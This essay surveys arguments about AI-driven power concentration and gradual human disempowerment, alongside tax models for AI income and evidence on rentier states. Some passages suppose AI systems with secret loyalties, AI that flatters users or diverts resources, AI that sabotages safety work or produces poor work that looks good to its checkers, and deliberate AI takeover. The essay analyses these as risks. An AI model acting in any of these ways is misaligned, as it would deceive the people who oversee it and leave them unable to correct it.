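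The three authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the person at the top. Someone who helped develop the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which might go undetected while armies and ministries adopted the systems. Or a small group could have sole use of the most capable AI for a time, which would give it better weapons, hacking tools and strategic advice than anyone else had.

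Their argument doesn't require full automation of the economy, since a plotter only has to replace the people whose refusal could stop the coup. The argument also depends on how developers design the AI systems. Soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and developers could train AI to do the same, so replacing people with AI might make a coup harder. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers and governments to agree on rules against helping anyone seize power, to have outsiders check systems for secret loyalties, and to share access to powerful AI among several institutions. A coup of this kind would concentrate power in human hands, at least at first.

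### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and his co-authors go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think that all people could lose power, without a coup and without any AI system trying to take over. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures today serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them in line through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and through implicit alignment, which rests on the need for human work and thought.
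3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

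The third claim needs an argument, because people could still vote after losing their jobs. The argument is that explicit control also relies on human work. A minister's orders take effect only if officials carry them out, and officials understand what they are doing and sometimes object. Consumers can influence companies only if they have money to spend. If AI did all the other work, votes and purchases would still have some effect, but fewer people would be in a position to notice and correct a mistake.

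People may also weaken their own position before AI can replace them. Kulveit and his co-authors call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student who expects AI to do most legal work in ten years has little reason to spend six years studying law, and a university with few applicants may close the course. Carvalho describes a similar loop with figures from programming contests. Google DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant, and the version released in 2023 beat 85 percent of contestants. If these results put school pupils off learning to program, the same system might beat 95 percent of the next generation without improving. Companies would then use it more, and even fewer pupils would learn to program.

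The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though their standard of living may rise. The workers in the last section's example, who earn 60 out of a total income of 4,060, would be in this position. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably obtain food, housing or safety. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if AI companies bid up the price of land and energy and people had too little influence to stop them.

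The feedback between the economy, the state and culture is meant to explain why people would not simply correct the problem. Suppose voters want a law that reserves certain jobs for people. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying against it, and a government that relies on taxes from those companies has a reason to listen. People who spend much of their day with AI companions may come to see the law as unfair to AI. Each time such a law fails, the companies grow richer, which makes the next one harder to pass.

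Each mechanism in this account seems plausible, but their combined strength is unknown. Feedback can also work in people's favour. A visible failure in one area, such as mass unemployment, might lead voters to support strict laws in the others, much as industrialisation led to the welfare state. The argument is also stronger for most people losing power than for everyone losing it. The companies in the example still have human owners, who benefit from what the companies do.

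### Measuring who can decide

Gradual change is hard to notice because each step looks small. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make such change measurable with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive.

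A five-member committee that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because there are ten ways to pick three members out of five. The table shows how these coalitions change as AI systems take over seats.

| AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed minimal coalitions | All-AI minimal coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
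| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

People lose most of their power early. With two AI members, people still hold three of the five seats, but all three must agree to decide anything without AI support. Once there are three AI members, they can decide everything by voting together, and people need at least one of them to pass anything.

Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their composition. In the table, only the composition changes, since there are always ten minimal coalitions of three. The other two metrics matter when the committee itself changes. If two people leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, so there are three minimal coalitions of two. The members are still all human, but fewer people take part.

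AI can reduce human influence in three ways: people lose their seats (human disenfranchisement), AI systems gain seats or votes (AI enfranchisement), or AI shapes the options people see (agenda control). Suppose the committee has five human members and an AI system picks three of 20 job applicants for it to consider. A count of votes still shows ten all-human coalitions. But if the committee cannot reopen the list, no group of members can appoint any of the other 17 applicants without the AI system. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with Boudreaux, describes agenda control as the most subtle of the three because people would not know what the system had left out.

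In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. RAND gives three reasons people might be unable to leave this state: the AI systems in control would have to agree to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use that power, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

Mathematically, the single coalition need not consist of AI. If the committee's human chair gained the right to decide everything alone, the committee would also have just one minimal coalition, containing only the chair. The formal end state therefore covers both ordinary dictatorship and rule by AI, and only the composition metric distinguishes them.

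Even a committee's composition may mislead, because it shows who the members are but not whom they obey. If three AI members follow the instructions of the company that supplies them, the head of that company controls the committee, and the all-AI coalition in the table is a case of power concentration. But if each AI member faithfully represents a different citizen who has no time to attend, those citizens may have lost nothing. Human members can also follow AI advice without thinking. RAND therefore suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. Those figures also need careful interpretation, since people have little reason to override good advice.

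People can have little influence now without having lost it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents people's effective influence at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, and uses a second number for the probability that they keep that influence or eventually regain it. A city that let an AI system run all its affairs for a year, and gave people no right to challenge or change its decisions, would score low on the first. It could still score high on the second if its officials kept their skills and the arrangement ended automatically. A city whose officials still sign every order but no longer understand what they are signing might score lower on the second. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could return to human decision-making, and that governments consider minimum levels of human participation in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure.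 A rule that every decisive coalition must include a person would allow the committee of five at most two AI members.

### Bargaining over the income from AI

Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, uses a growth model to study what people could demand from the owners of AI. Output comes from ordinary capital, AI capital and human labour. AI capital grows through research and self-improvement, and if it improves faster than it wears out, it grows without limit. He measures human economic power by the labour share and concludes that both it and wages fall towards zero.

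His proof that wages vanish does not work for the economy he describes. It holds only if a parameter called ρ, which sets how easily machines can replace workers, is greater than 1. In the standard form of this equation, ρ cannot exceed 1, the value at which a machine is a perfect replacement. As capital grows, the wage stays constant if ρ is 1 and rises if ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ at 0.5, equal weights for labour and capital, and one unit of labour, increasing capital from 1 to 10,000 raises the wage from 0.5 to about 25, while the labour share falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. A related result, on AI capital that stops growing, has a sign error that makes the final amount of capital negative. The labour share still falls after these corrections, as other growth models predict.

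Stiefenhofer then treats redistribution as a repeated bargain between people and the owners of AI capital. The government taxes income from AI capital and pays out the proceeds as a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He finds that stable bargains exist but can collapse if political power becomes too concentrated or technology changes unexpectedly. He adds that if AI systems come to act on goals of their own, the terms may have to suit them too.

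Such a bargain lasts only while both sides would lose something by ending it. The owners would lose little if people could not strike, rebel or outvote them. Stiefenhofer's model therefore has the problem that Acemoglu and Robinson identified, that a promise to keep paying needs something to back it up.

His measure of power also counts only wages, so a family that lived on shares and owned half of the world's AI would have no economic power by that measure.

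### Whether owners stay in charge

One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online, makes this argument for three cases. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can build more compute quickly, and income from capital will still be much larger. If AI systems earned more than their running costs, governments could tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to people.

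The notes apply the same reasoning to culture and the state. AI may produce most films and books, but people with money would decide which sell. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems were truthful, these leaders would know in advance that they were about to lose control and could agree to prevent it. The notes also dispute that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. Someone who follows a good doctor's advice has more control over their health, and AI that really served people could help them in the same way.

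This reply does not identify any protection for people who own little. The notes accept that economic power would become highly concentrated. They guess that everyone losing power to AI that works as intended is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not work as intended.

### How safe ownership would be

A share in an AI company is worth something because courts enforce contracts, police carry out court orders, and governments choose not to confiscate it. Carvalho warns that the powerful might go beyond charging high prices and expropriate people. A government that could ignore striking workers could also ignore small shareholders, because neither group could do it much harm.

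Another reason governments respect property is that investors avoid countries that confiscate it. This reason would weaken if the government or its allies already owned enough machines to build all the others they wanted. Large owners might still insist on strict property law to protect themselves from each other, and small owners would benefit if the same rules applied to everyone. But large owners could change company law in ways that hurt only small ones, for example by letting a company issue cheap new shares to insiders. If insiders issued themselves nine new shares for every existing one at almost no cost, a family that owned 1 percent of the company would keep all its shares but own only 0.1 percent of the company.

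Taxation is a safeguard with a similar weakness. According to the notes, humans can tax AI income, but governments levy the taxes and decide who gets the money. Owners may also find ways to have no taxable income. Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays workers, and buys food and services, and the state can tax each of these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land and ran its household, the state would have no transactions left to tax. A government could still tax the land and the factory, if it had the power and the will.

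So ownership gives people lasting power only if they can defend it, for example through votes that count, courts that the government obeys, or control over AI systems that could resist. People with large holdings would be more likely to have those defenses. The ownership reply is therefore stronger for the few people who already control AI companies and governments than for a household that hopes to live on a small portfolio.

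### Whether the few could lose control too

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition could make even powerful people lose out. An owner who checks every decision is slower than one who lets AI decide, so the careless owner's business grows faster. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* answers that the careless owner still owns the business. If the AI is loyal, its owner can leave it alone for 30 years and come back much richer. Competition would then move wealth from careful owners to careless ones, but not from people to AI.

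The notes also argue that leaders could agree to limit the competition, because they would face each other repeatedly. Suppose two leaders each get a payoff of 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, that one gets 5 and the other gets 0. A leader who breaks the agreement gains 2 in the first year but loses 2 in every later year if the other races in response. Holding back is therefore the better choice as long as both expect the contest to go on. If winning one year's race would give a leader a permanent advantage, that leader would have no later losses to fear, and the agreement would probably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to fear this kind of lead.

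The outcome changes if AI is slightly unfaithful, for example because it flatters its users or uses some resources for purposes that nobody chose. Owners would then lose a little control every year unless they kept checking the AI, and checking would make them fall behind owners who didn't. In the notes, the best version of the opposing argument is a scenario of this kind, with about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt the models for particular customers. Imperfect AI gives its users an advantage over competitors, so they come to believe that its faults don't matter, or that AI has a right to pursue its own aims. They prefer assistants that play down the danger. The people who worry most use AI less and start fewer companies, so their share of wealth shrinks.

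This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat unreliable for a long time without becoming openly hostile. According to the notes, this probably would not last. Millions of AI systems could work on making AI reliable much faster than people could, and those that were mostly faithful would help correct the remaining faults. Less faithful systems might sabotage the work, and the danger would then be a deliberate AI takeover instead of a slow drift. But systems could also, without sabotaging anything, do poor work that looked good to the people checking it, and the faults might then persist for years.

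According to the notes, people would also understand a gradual problem better as it develops, and would have AI to help them solve it. Much would depend on who still had the power to act by then. Company heads and political leaders who noticed they were losing control would have the motive and the means to stop it. But ordinary people might have lost their influence to those leaders much earlier, and the leaders would have little reason to give it back.

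## Tax models: how people could be supported when wages no longer pay for the state

Rich countries now rely mainly on taxes on work, which would bring in little if wages became a tiny part of income. To support people who no longer earn wages, governments would need to tax something else. Economists use tax models to work out what governments could tax and how much each tax would reduce output. These models usually assume that the government wants to help people and has the power to collect the taxes, so they can show how support could work but not whether anyone would provide it.

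### Two stages

Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, expect transformative AI to undermine today's taxes in two stages. In the first, machines replace most human work, so taxes on wages fail, but people still buy most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also absorb a growing share of output, for example as chips and power stations that serve no human buyer, so taxes on consumption fail too. That leaves taxes on the AI capital itself.

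Economists usually treat taxes on capital as a last resort because they can slow growth. People invest less if the government taxes the "normal" return, the minimum that investors need, but an investment is still worth making if the government taxes only the rent, which is the return above that minimum. The standard advice is to tax wages, consumption and rent and leave the normal return untaxed, although not all economists agree.

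### The limit on labour taxes

A tax on wages cannot raise more than people earn, and it raises less than that because people work less as the rate goes up. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most it can raise as a share of output is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, so 1 − α is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when they keep less of their pay. As α approaches 1, the top of the fraction approaches zero and the bottom approaches 1, so revenue falls to zero. The table uses ε = 0.5, which means people work about 0.5 percent less if the share of pay they keep falls by 1 percent.

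| Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

All US taxes together raise about 25 percent of output. If the labour share fell to 30 percent, the government would have to take more than four fifths of all wages to collect that much from wages alone.

The amount raised by a tax on wages need not fall, however. In the earlier example, total wages stay at 60 while output grows from 100 to 4,060. A 40 percent tax on wages would raise 24 in both cases, which is 24 percent of output at first but only 0.6 percent later. The government could still pay for the same schools if prices did not rise, but it could do very little about the gap between workers and owners.

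### Why consumption taxes take over

People pay a consumption tax whenever they spend, whether the money comes from wages, shares or savings. Korinek and Lockwood show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25 percent sales tax, for example, 100 in wages or savings buys goods priced at 80 before tax.

A consumption tax does not discourage saving. If the tax takes 20 percent of spending and savings earn 10 percent, someone with 100 can buy goods worth 80 now or 88 next year, so the return on waiting is still 10 percent. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that return to 5 percent.

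If nobody worked, the tax rate could in theory be extremely high. Suppose that one family has 90 to spend and another has 10, and the government splits the revenue equally between them. A tax of 100 percent would leave them with goods worth 70 and 30, and a tax of 900 percent would leave them with 54 and 46. In the model, the tax does not reduce the total because it does not change how much capital people build.

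In practice, people would respond to a 900 percent tax by evading it, buying on the black market or making more things at home. Korinek and Lockwood accept that taxes on capital would therefore still have a secondary role. More ordinary rates look manageable. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent could replace all present US taxes.

Consumption taxes have two other weaknesses. Rich people spend a smaller share of their income, so Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect these taxes to reduce inequality less than taxes on capital would. And when people live on state payments, the tax they pay is the government's own money coming back, so only spending from other income raises new revenue. If a family receives 50 from the state and spends it all, including a 25 percent sales tax, 10 goes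 back to the government.

### The harvesting problem

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 a year, of which AI companies reinvest 950 and people consume 50. A 37.5 percent consumption tax would raise about 19, less than 2 percent of output. Consumption could be this small a share of output if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems accumulated resources for goals of their own.

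Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's choice of how much to tax to harvesting a growing tree. In their model, an AI entity owns all the capital, spends a fixed part of what it produces on its own goals, and reinvests the rest. The government takes a constant share every year, and people live entirely on that. Taking too much slows the growth of capital at the expense of later generations, while taking too little leaves people needlessly poor now.

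The best tax rate is the human discount rate, 1 − β, which measures people's impatience. Here β is the value people place on well-being next year compared with the same well-being today. Economists often put β at about 0.96, which gives a tax rate of 4 percent. The AI's productivity and goals don't affect the result.

Suppose AI capital worth 100 returns 10 percent a year and the government takes 4 percent of its value. In the first year the capital earns 10, pays 4 and grows to 106. The payment then rises by 6 percent a year and reaches about 12.8 after twenty years. (In the model itself the government takes its share after the year's return, so the first payment would be 4.4.)

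| Yearly tax on the capital | First payment | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 9.3 | 43.4 |
| 4% | 4 | 12.8 | 41.1 |
| 8% | 8 | 11.9 | 17.7 |
| 12% | 12 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

A government that took 8 percent would at first pay people twice as much as one that took 4 percent. But the capital would grow by only 2 percent a year, so after 18 years the payments would fall behind those from the 4 percent tax, and after 40 years they would be less than half as large. At 12 percent, the government would take more than the capital earned, and the payments would shrink every year.

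The 4 percent figure depends on an assumption about how people weigh having more now against having more later. Fast growth gives them a reason to wait, because whatever they leave invested will multiply. It also gives them a reason to take more now, because they will be rich later anyway. In the main version of the model, these reasons exactly cancel. With another common assumption, and capital that grows by 20 percent a year before tax, the best rate is about 11 percent.

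The model also assumes that the AI entity pays, although people who own and earn nothing would have little power to make it pay. The calculation is useful to a government that still has power over AI capital, or to a non-profit that runs AI for people's benefit. For a non-profit, the result means spending about 4 percent of its resources on people each year and reinvesting the rest.

### Whether the profit lies in the machines or the models

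Well before Stage 2, governments would have to decide which part of the AI industry to tax, and two models from 2026 imply opposite answers.

Growiec and colleagues expect income to end up with the owners of hardware. Once AI can do all cognitive work, anyone with a computer can run another copy of it, so software becomes plentiful while chips and robots stay scarce. In their framework, physical capital's share of income rises towards 100 percent and AI software's share falls towards zero. Taxes on AI software would reduce inequality for a while but have almost no effect in the long run.

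In contrast, Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes that the lasting profit comes from the models. Anyone can buy chips, so competition removes most of the profit from owning them, while the owner of a leading model can keep charging far more than it costs to run. Based on how far dominant companies in other industries price above cost, he assumes that this profit equals a quarter of the value that cognitive work and AI add, or about 13 percent of the country's output.

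The disagreement is mostly about competition. Growiec and colleagues are closer to the truth if many companies offer equally good models, because the software rent then disappears, while Wossnig is closer if a few companies keep their lead. A government that does not know which will happen needs a tax that applies to the profit wherever it arises.

### A country that imports its AI

Wossnig simulates 2,000 households in a country like Britain, where an American or Chinese company owns the AI. The company's British branch pays the parent a licence fee for the model and deducts it as a cost, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing. The owner spends the fees on British shares and eventually holds about 69 percent of the country's capital. The table shows how much different taxes change this.

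| Tax | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | 0% | 69% |
| 15% on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% on licence fees as they leave, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |
| The robot and AI revenue taxes together | 5.2% | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because robots stay where they work, but it does not apply to the rent from the models. The taxes on AI revenue and licence fees apply to that rent and also leave the owner with less money to buy British companies. The 30 percent rate is only an illustration, since tax treaties usually cap such charges at much lower levels.

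The ownership result depends on the foreign supplier spending all its fees on British assets. If it spent them on goods instead, it would end up owning none of Britain's capital. Britain would keep its companies but still be poorer, because there would be less investment and output would be roughly 25 to 30 percent lower.

Because these taxes apply to sales in Britain, the company cannot avoid them by moving its servers abroad, but it can lower them by booking the fees in a low-tax country. In the simulation with the full set of taxes, including the one on licence fees, booking the fees this way cuts government revenue from 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output and raises the foreign share of capital from 34 to 48 percent.

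Wossnig also tests a yearly tax on household wealth. The Gini coefficient for wealth is 0 when all households own the same amount and close to 1 when one household owns everything. It is about 0.63 without the tax, 0.19 with a 1 percent tax and 0.15 with a 2 percent tax, and higher rates don't lower it further. Capital flight is modest, with each percentage point of tax moving about 2 percent of household wealth abroad. With a 5 percent tax, about 7.6 percent is offshore.

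These figures are weak evidence that capital flight would be modest in reality, because Wossnig set the rate of flight himself, using studies of how wealthy people have responded to wealth taxes. The owners of AI companies might be much more mobile. He also assumes that share prices would not fall when the government takes shares, and he regards the drop in inequality as an upper limit. A wealth tax cannot reach owners who live in another country. It would be more useful in the United States, where the owners of the leading companies live, but it might drive some of them away.

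### Taxes on tokens, compute and rent

AI companies usually bill by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes that these companies pay a percentage of what they bill as tax. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens, and countries without AI companies of their own could tax the tokens their residents use.

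American politicians and business people have made similar proposals. According to Wossnig, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggested a 10 percent surcharge, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, floated a 3 percent tax on revenue from model use. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge on each token instead. The commentator Dave Friedman objected that token prices have been falling about 200-fold a year. A 1-cent charge on 10 cents' worth of tokens is 10 percent of the price. After one such fall, the same tokens would cost a twentieth of a cent, and the charge would be 20 times the price.

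A percentage charge avoids this problem but not others. Companies could under-report tokens, since the same text can be split up in several ways and some models use tokens that customers never see. A firm could also avoid the charge by running a free model on its own computers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to check token counts without access to the inside of the model.

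Their proposal also conflicts with its aim of removing the tax advantage of replacing workers with AI. It would exempt AI that businesses buy, because taxing it would discourage useful investment, so an employer choosing between a clerk and an AI agent would pay no token tax on the agent. Korinek and Lockwood's broader consumption tax would not change that choice either, but it would collect revenue when people buy what the agent helped to produce.

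A compute tax falls on chips or on the calculations they perform. Chips are easier to count than tokens, but Korinek and Lockwood would mostly wait until Stage 2 to tax them. If the tax came earlier, a hospital that used AI to read scans would have to pay more for its computers, and patients might wait longer for a diagnosis.

Irwin and colleagues add that a compute tax poorly reflects the value of what AI produces. If a better program writes the same website with half the calculations, the tax halves even though the website is worth just as much. But the tax they propose, a percentage of the customer's bill, has a similar flaw, because it also halves if the company passes the saving on to its customers.

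Taxing rent would avoid most of this damage, but governments often can't tell rent from a reward for taking risks. Suppose ten start-ups cost 10 each, nine fail, and the tenth pays back 110. Together the investors earn 10 on 100, which may be no more than a normal return. A government that looked only at the tenth company would see a profit of 100 on an outlay of 10. If it took 90 percent of that profit, the investors as a group would get back only 20 of their 100. The government could avoid this by bearing the same share of losses as it takes of gains, but few governments would find that easy. Rent from land and minerals is easier to identify, but natural resources still account for less than 5 percent of income, according to figures that Growiec and colleagues take from Trammell and Patel.

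### Owning a share of AI

Governments could also give people part of the capital instead of taxing its owners every year. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, like those Alaska and Norway built from oil income. Universal basic capital gives each person a stake in AI companies. Under a windfall clause, a company promises in advance to share its profits if they become exceptionally large.

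None of these options is free. If a government buys shares at the market price, taxpayers have to fund the purchase. If investors already expect AI companies to become enormously profitable, the price will reflect this. The shares still provide insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood point out, because they gain value just as wages disappear if AI replaces most work. If AI disappoints, the shares earn little, but wages still support people.

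| Instrument | Who pays | What it distorts | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax on final use | People who buy AI services, or the companies that sell them | Choice between taxed and untaxed services | Misreport tokens or run a private model |
| Compute tax | Owners of chips, and later their customers | Investment in data centres | Build in another country |
| Rent tax | Owners of scarce assets or dominant companies | Little if officials identify rent correctly, risky investment if not | Book profits abroad |
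| Sovereign wealth fund | Taxpayers who fund the purchases | Depends on the tax used | Depends on the tax used |
| Universal basic capital | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | Investment, if owners fear further demands | Move the company |
| Windfall clause | Shareholders of companies that sign | Little | Refuse to sign, or move profits to another firm |

Growiec and colleagues describe a plan for universal basic capital that would base each company's contribution on its sales in the country. This would make avoidance harder, because a company could not lower its contribution by moving its headquarters.

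In their comparison, the most effective policies are universal basic capital and a basic income funded by taxes on capital, provided the payments rise with capital income. But their framework is mainly an accounting exercise. It shows who would receive income under each policy without modelling how owners would respond, so it cannot be used to estimate how much any of these policies would reduce investment.

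### Payments, shares and public services

A household could receive the same support in three ways and depend on different people each time.

A yearly payment lasts only as long as politicians keep voting for it, and it can shrink relative to capital income even if they never cut it. Suppose capital earns 100 a year and the government pays out 30 of it. If capital income grows to 1,000 and the payment stays at 30, people's share falls from 30 percent to 3 percent. Parliament could link the payment to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against this.

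The income of people who owned 30 percent of the capital would rise to 300 without another vote. As long as the government obeys the courts, property is also usually safer than benefits, which politicians can reduce in the next budget.

The form of ownership also matters. Growiec and colleagues argue that people must not be able to sell their basic capital, or the shares would end up with the rich again. But then a family in trouble could not sell its shares to pay for a move or start a business. Someone else might also vote on its behalf at company meetings. The government decides how much a sovereign wealth fund pays out, so a household living on the fund is in much the same position as one living on yearly payments.

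The state could also provide AI directly, as a free doctor, tutor or legal adviser. This would protect people from high prices but make them depend on whoever runs the service. If the state rented the underlying model from a company, people would depend on the company too. They would still need money for food and housing.

A household that received 20 from each of three sources would lose only a third of its income if one failed, which is safer than receiving all 60 from one source. But this protection is limited because all three rely on the same government to collect taxes, enforce ownership or run the service.

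### Whether to act early

The bargaining problem in the previous section is a political reason to act early. Workers can still strike and governments still need their taxes, so Irwin and colleagues want token taxes in law before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. In Wossnig's simulations, starting a wealth tax later also leaves the country more unequal, and each further delay does more harm than the last because large fortunes have had longer to compound.

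The main objection to taxing AI early is that it would slow useful investment. In Wossnig's model, if the AI company offers less as taxes rise, output is about 22 percent lower, although the government still collects more at higher rates. The size of that loss is a guess, since no country has taxed AI for long enough to measure it. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by the economist Thümmel, who found that governments should subsidise robots while automation is new and tax them only once robots are cheap and inequality has grown.

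There may also be little AI profit to tax at first. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy with a single AI company and find that its early profits are too small to compensate the workers it displaces. To compensate them fully, the government would also have to tax people whose pay rises because of AI, such as the engineers who build it. Later, a tax on the company's profits would be enough to keep the displaced workers at their old standard of living.

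Small countries that introduce token taxes also risk retaliation. Irwin and colleagues point out that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies, and they suggest that groups of countries introduce token taxes together.

A government could reduce the harm to investment by passing a tax law now that takes effect later, for example once AI profits or capital's share of income exceed a certain level. Irwin and colleagues favour such thresholds. But AI companies would have years to lobby for repeal, and by the time the tax was due, they might be much richer and the government might need workers much less. Shares that people already hold are harder to take away quietly, since millions of families would notice the loss.

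## Historical evidence: how states treated people whose work or taxes they did not need

Many writers on AI doubt that governments would support people who no longer earn wages, although tax models usually assume they would want to. The main evidence these writers give comes from countries that depend on oil income, where governments have for decades had a large income that most of their people did little to produce. Since about 1980 these countries have been slower than others to become democracies, but some of them look after their citizens very well.

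### The rentier state

The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran. Such a state receives substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, also considered the foreign origin of the money crucial. In his definition, which Ross cites, the money must also go directly to the state, and only a few people can take part in producing it. Oil fits well because foreigners buy it, the state usually owns it, and pumping it takes few workers.

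The political argument starts with early modern England and France, where kings who tried to raise taxes met demands for a say in government. A ruler with oil revenue can avoid such demands by not taxing people, and can also use the money to buy loyalty with jobs and subsidies or to pay for a larger police force.

Scholars disagreed about how this would affect living standards, according to Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom *The Intelligence Curse* quotes at length. Rentier-state theorists often expected rulers to pacify people with generous welfare, while formal modelers expected a small elite to keep the money and everyone else to go without. The claim that governments neglect people they do not need comes from the second group. It is about welfare, whereas most of the statistical research is about democracy.

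### Oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 for democracy. He tested whether the size of a country's fuel exports relative to its economy predicted its score five years later, controlling for income, religion, membership of the OECD club of mostly rich countries, and its earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in these exports lowered the score by 0.49 points. A country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals also lowered the score, but farm exports, including food, did not. This fits the theory, since farming employs many people and produces little rent.

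The effect was much smaller in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that finds its first oil and exports $10 billion of it a year. His model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

Ross then added possible explanations for oil's effect on democracy to his equation. If oil harms democracy by letting rulers tax less, the effect of oil itself should shrink once taxes are taken into account. It shrank by only 17 percent. Accounting for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and accounting for military spending by 6 percent, so most of the effect remained unexplained. The political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross cites, doubted the tax argument altogether. He wrote that heavy taxes in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

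Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries can mislead. A badly governed country may have few industries besides oil and be undemocratic for the same reasons. They therefore took 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals and compared each with its own past, using data going back to 1800. In eight countries, democracy tended to be weaker when resource income was higher. In 19 it tended to be stronger, and 26 showed no clear pattern. Statistical tests on a larger group of countries also gave no sign that oil harmed democracy.

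Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Comparing an oil state only with its own past does not show what would have happened without oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. Most of the two centuries of data also provide little evidence, because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person before 1918, and foreign companies kept most of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, their share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

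The table shows the chance that a country would become a democracy in a given year.

| Period | Countries with little or no oil | Countries with over $100 of oil income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

At these rates, a country without oil would have a 56 percent chance of becoming a democracy over the 22 years of the later period, compared with 29 percent for a country with oil. The gap is even wider for countries with over $500 of oil income per person.

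The reply makes a strong case that something changed around 1980, but a weaker one about why. Andersen and Ross write that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. They estimate that oil explains only about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984, and they cite other research which found that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on existing democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, likewise suggest that the harm may occur only at certain times or places. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while income from natural resources helped them industrialise.

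If nationalisation was the cause, it matters who collects the income from AI. A government would become a rentier in this sense only if it received much of that income. If private companies kept it, the danger would come from the companies' own power, which these studies do not measure.

### Whether taxpayers watch their government more closely

Country comparisons provide little evidence on whether paying taxes makes people watch their government. In *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013), the political scientist Laura Paler tested this with about 1,900 people in Blora, a district in Central Java, Indonesia. She ran a public awareness campaign and randomly varied whether it led people to think of the district's money as their own taxes or as a windfall. People in the tax group were more willing to monitor the government and to take action against the politicians in office. Because she assigned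 the groups randomly, existing differences between taxpayers and other people are unlikely to explain the result. The experiment measured what citizens did after the campaign, but not whether officials then governed better.

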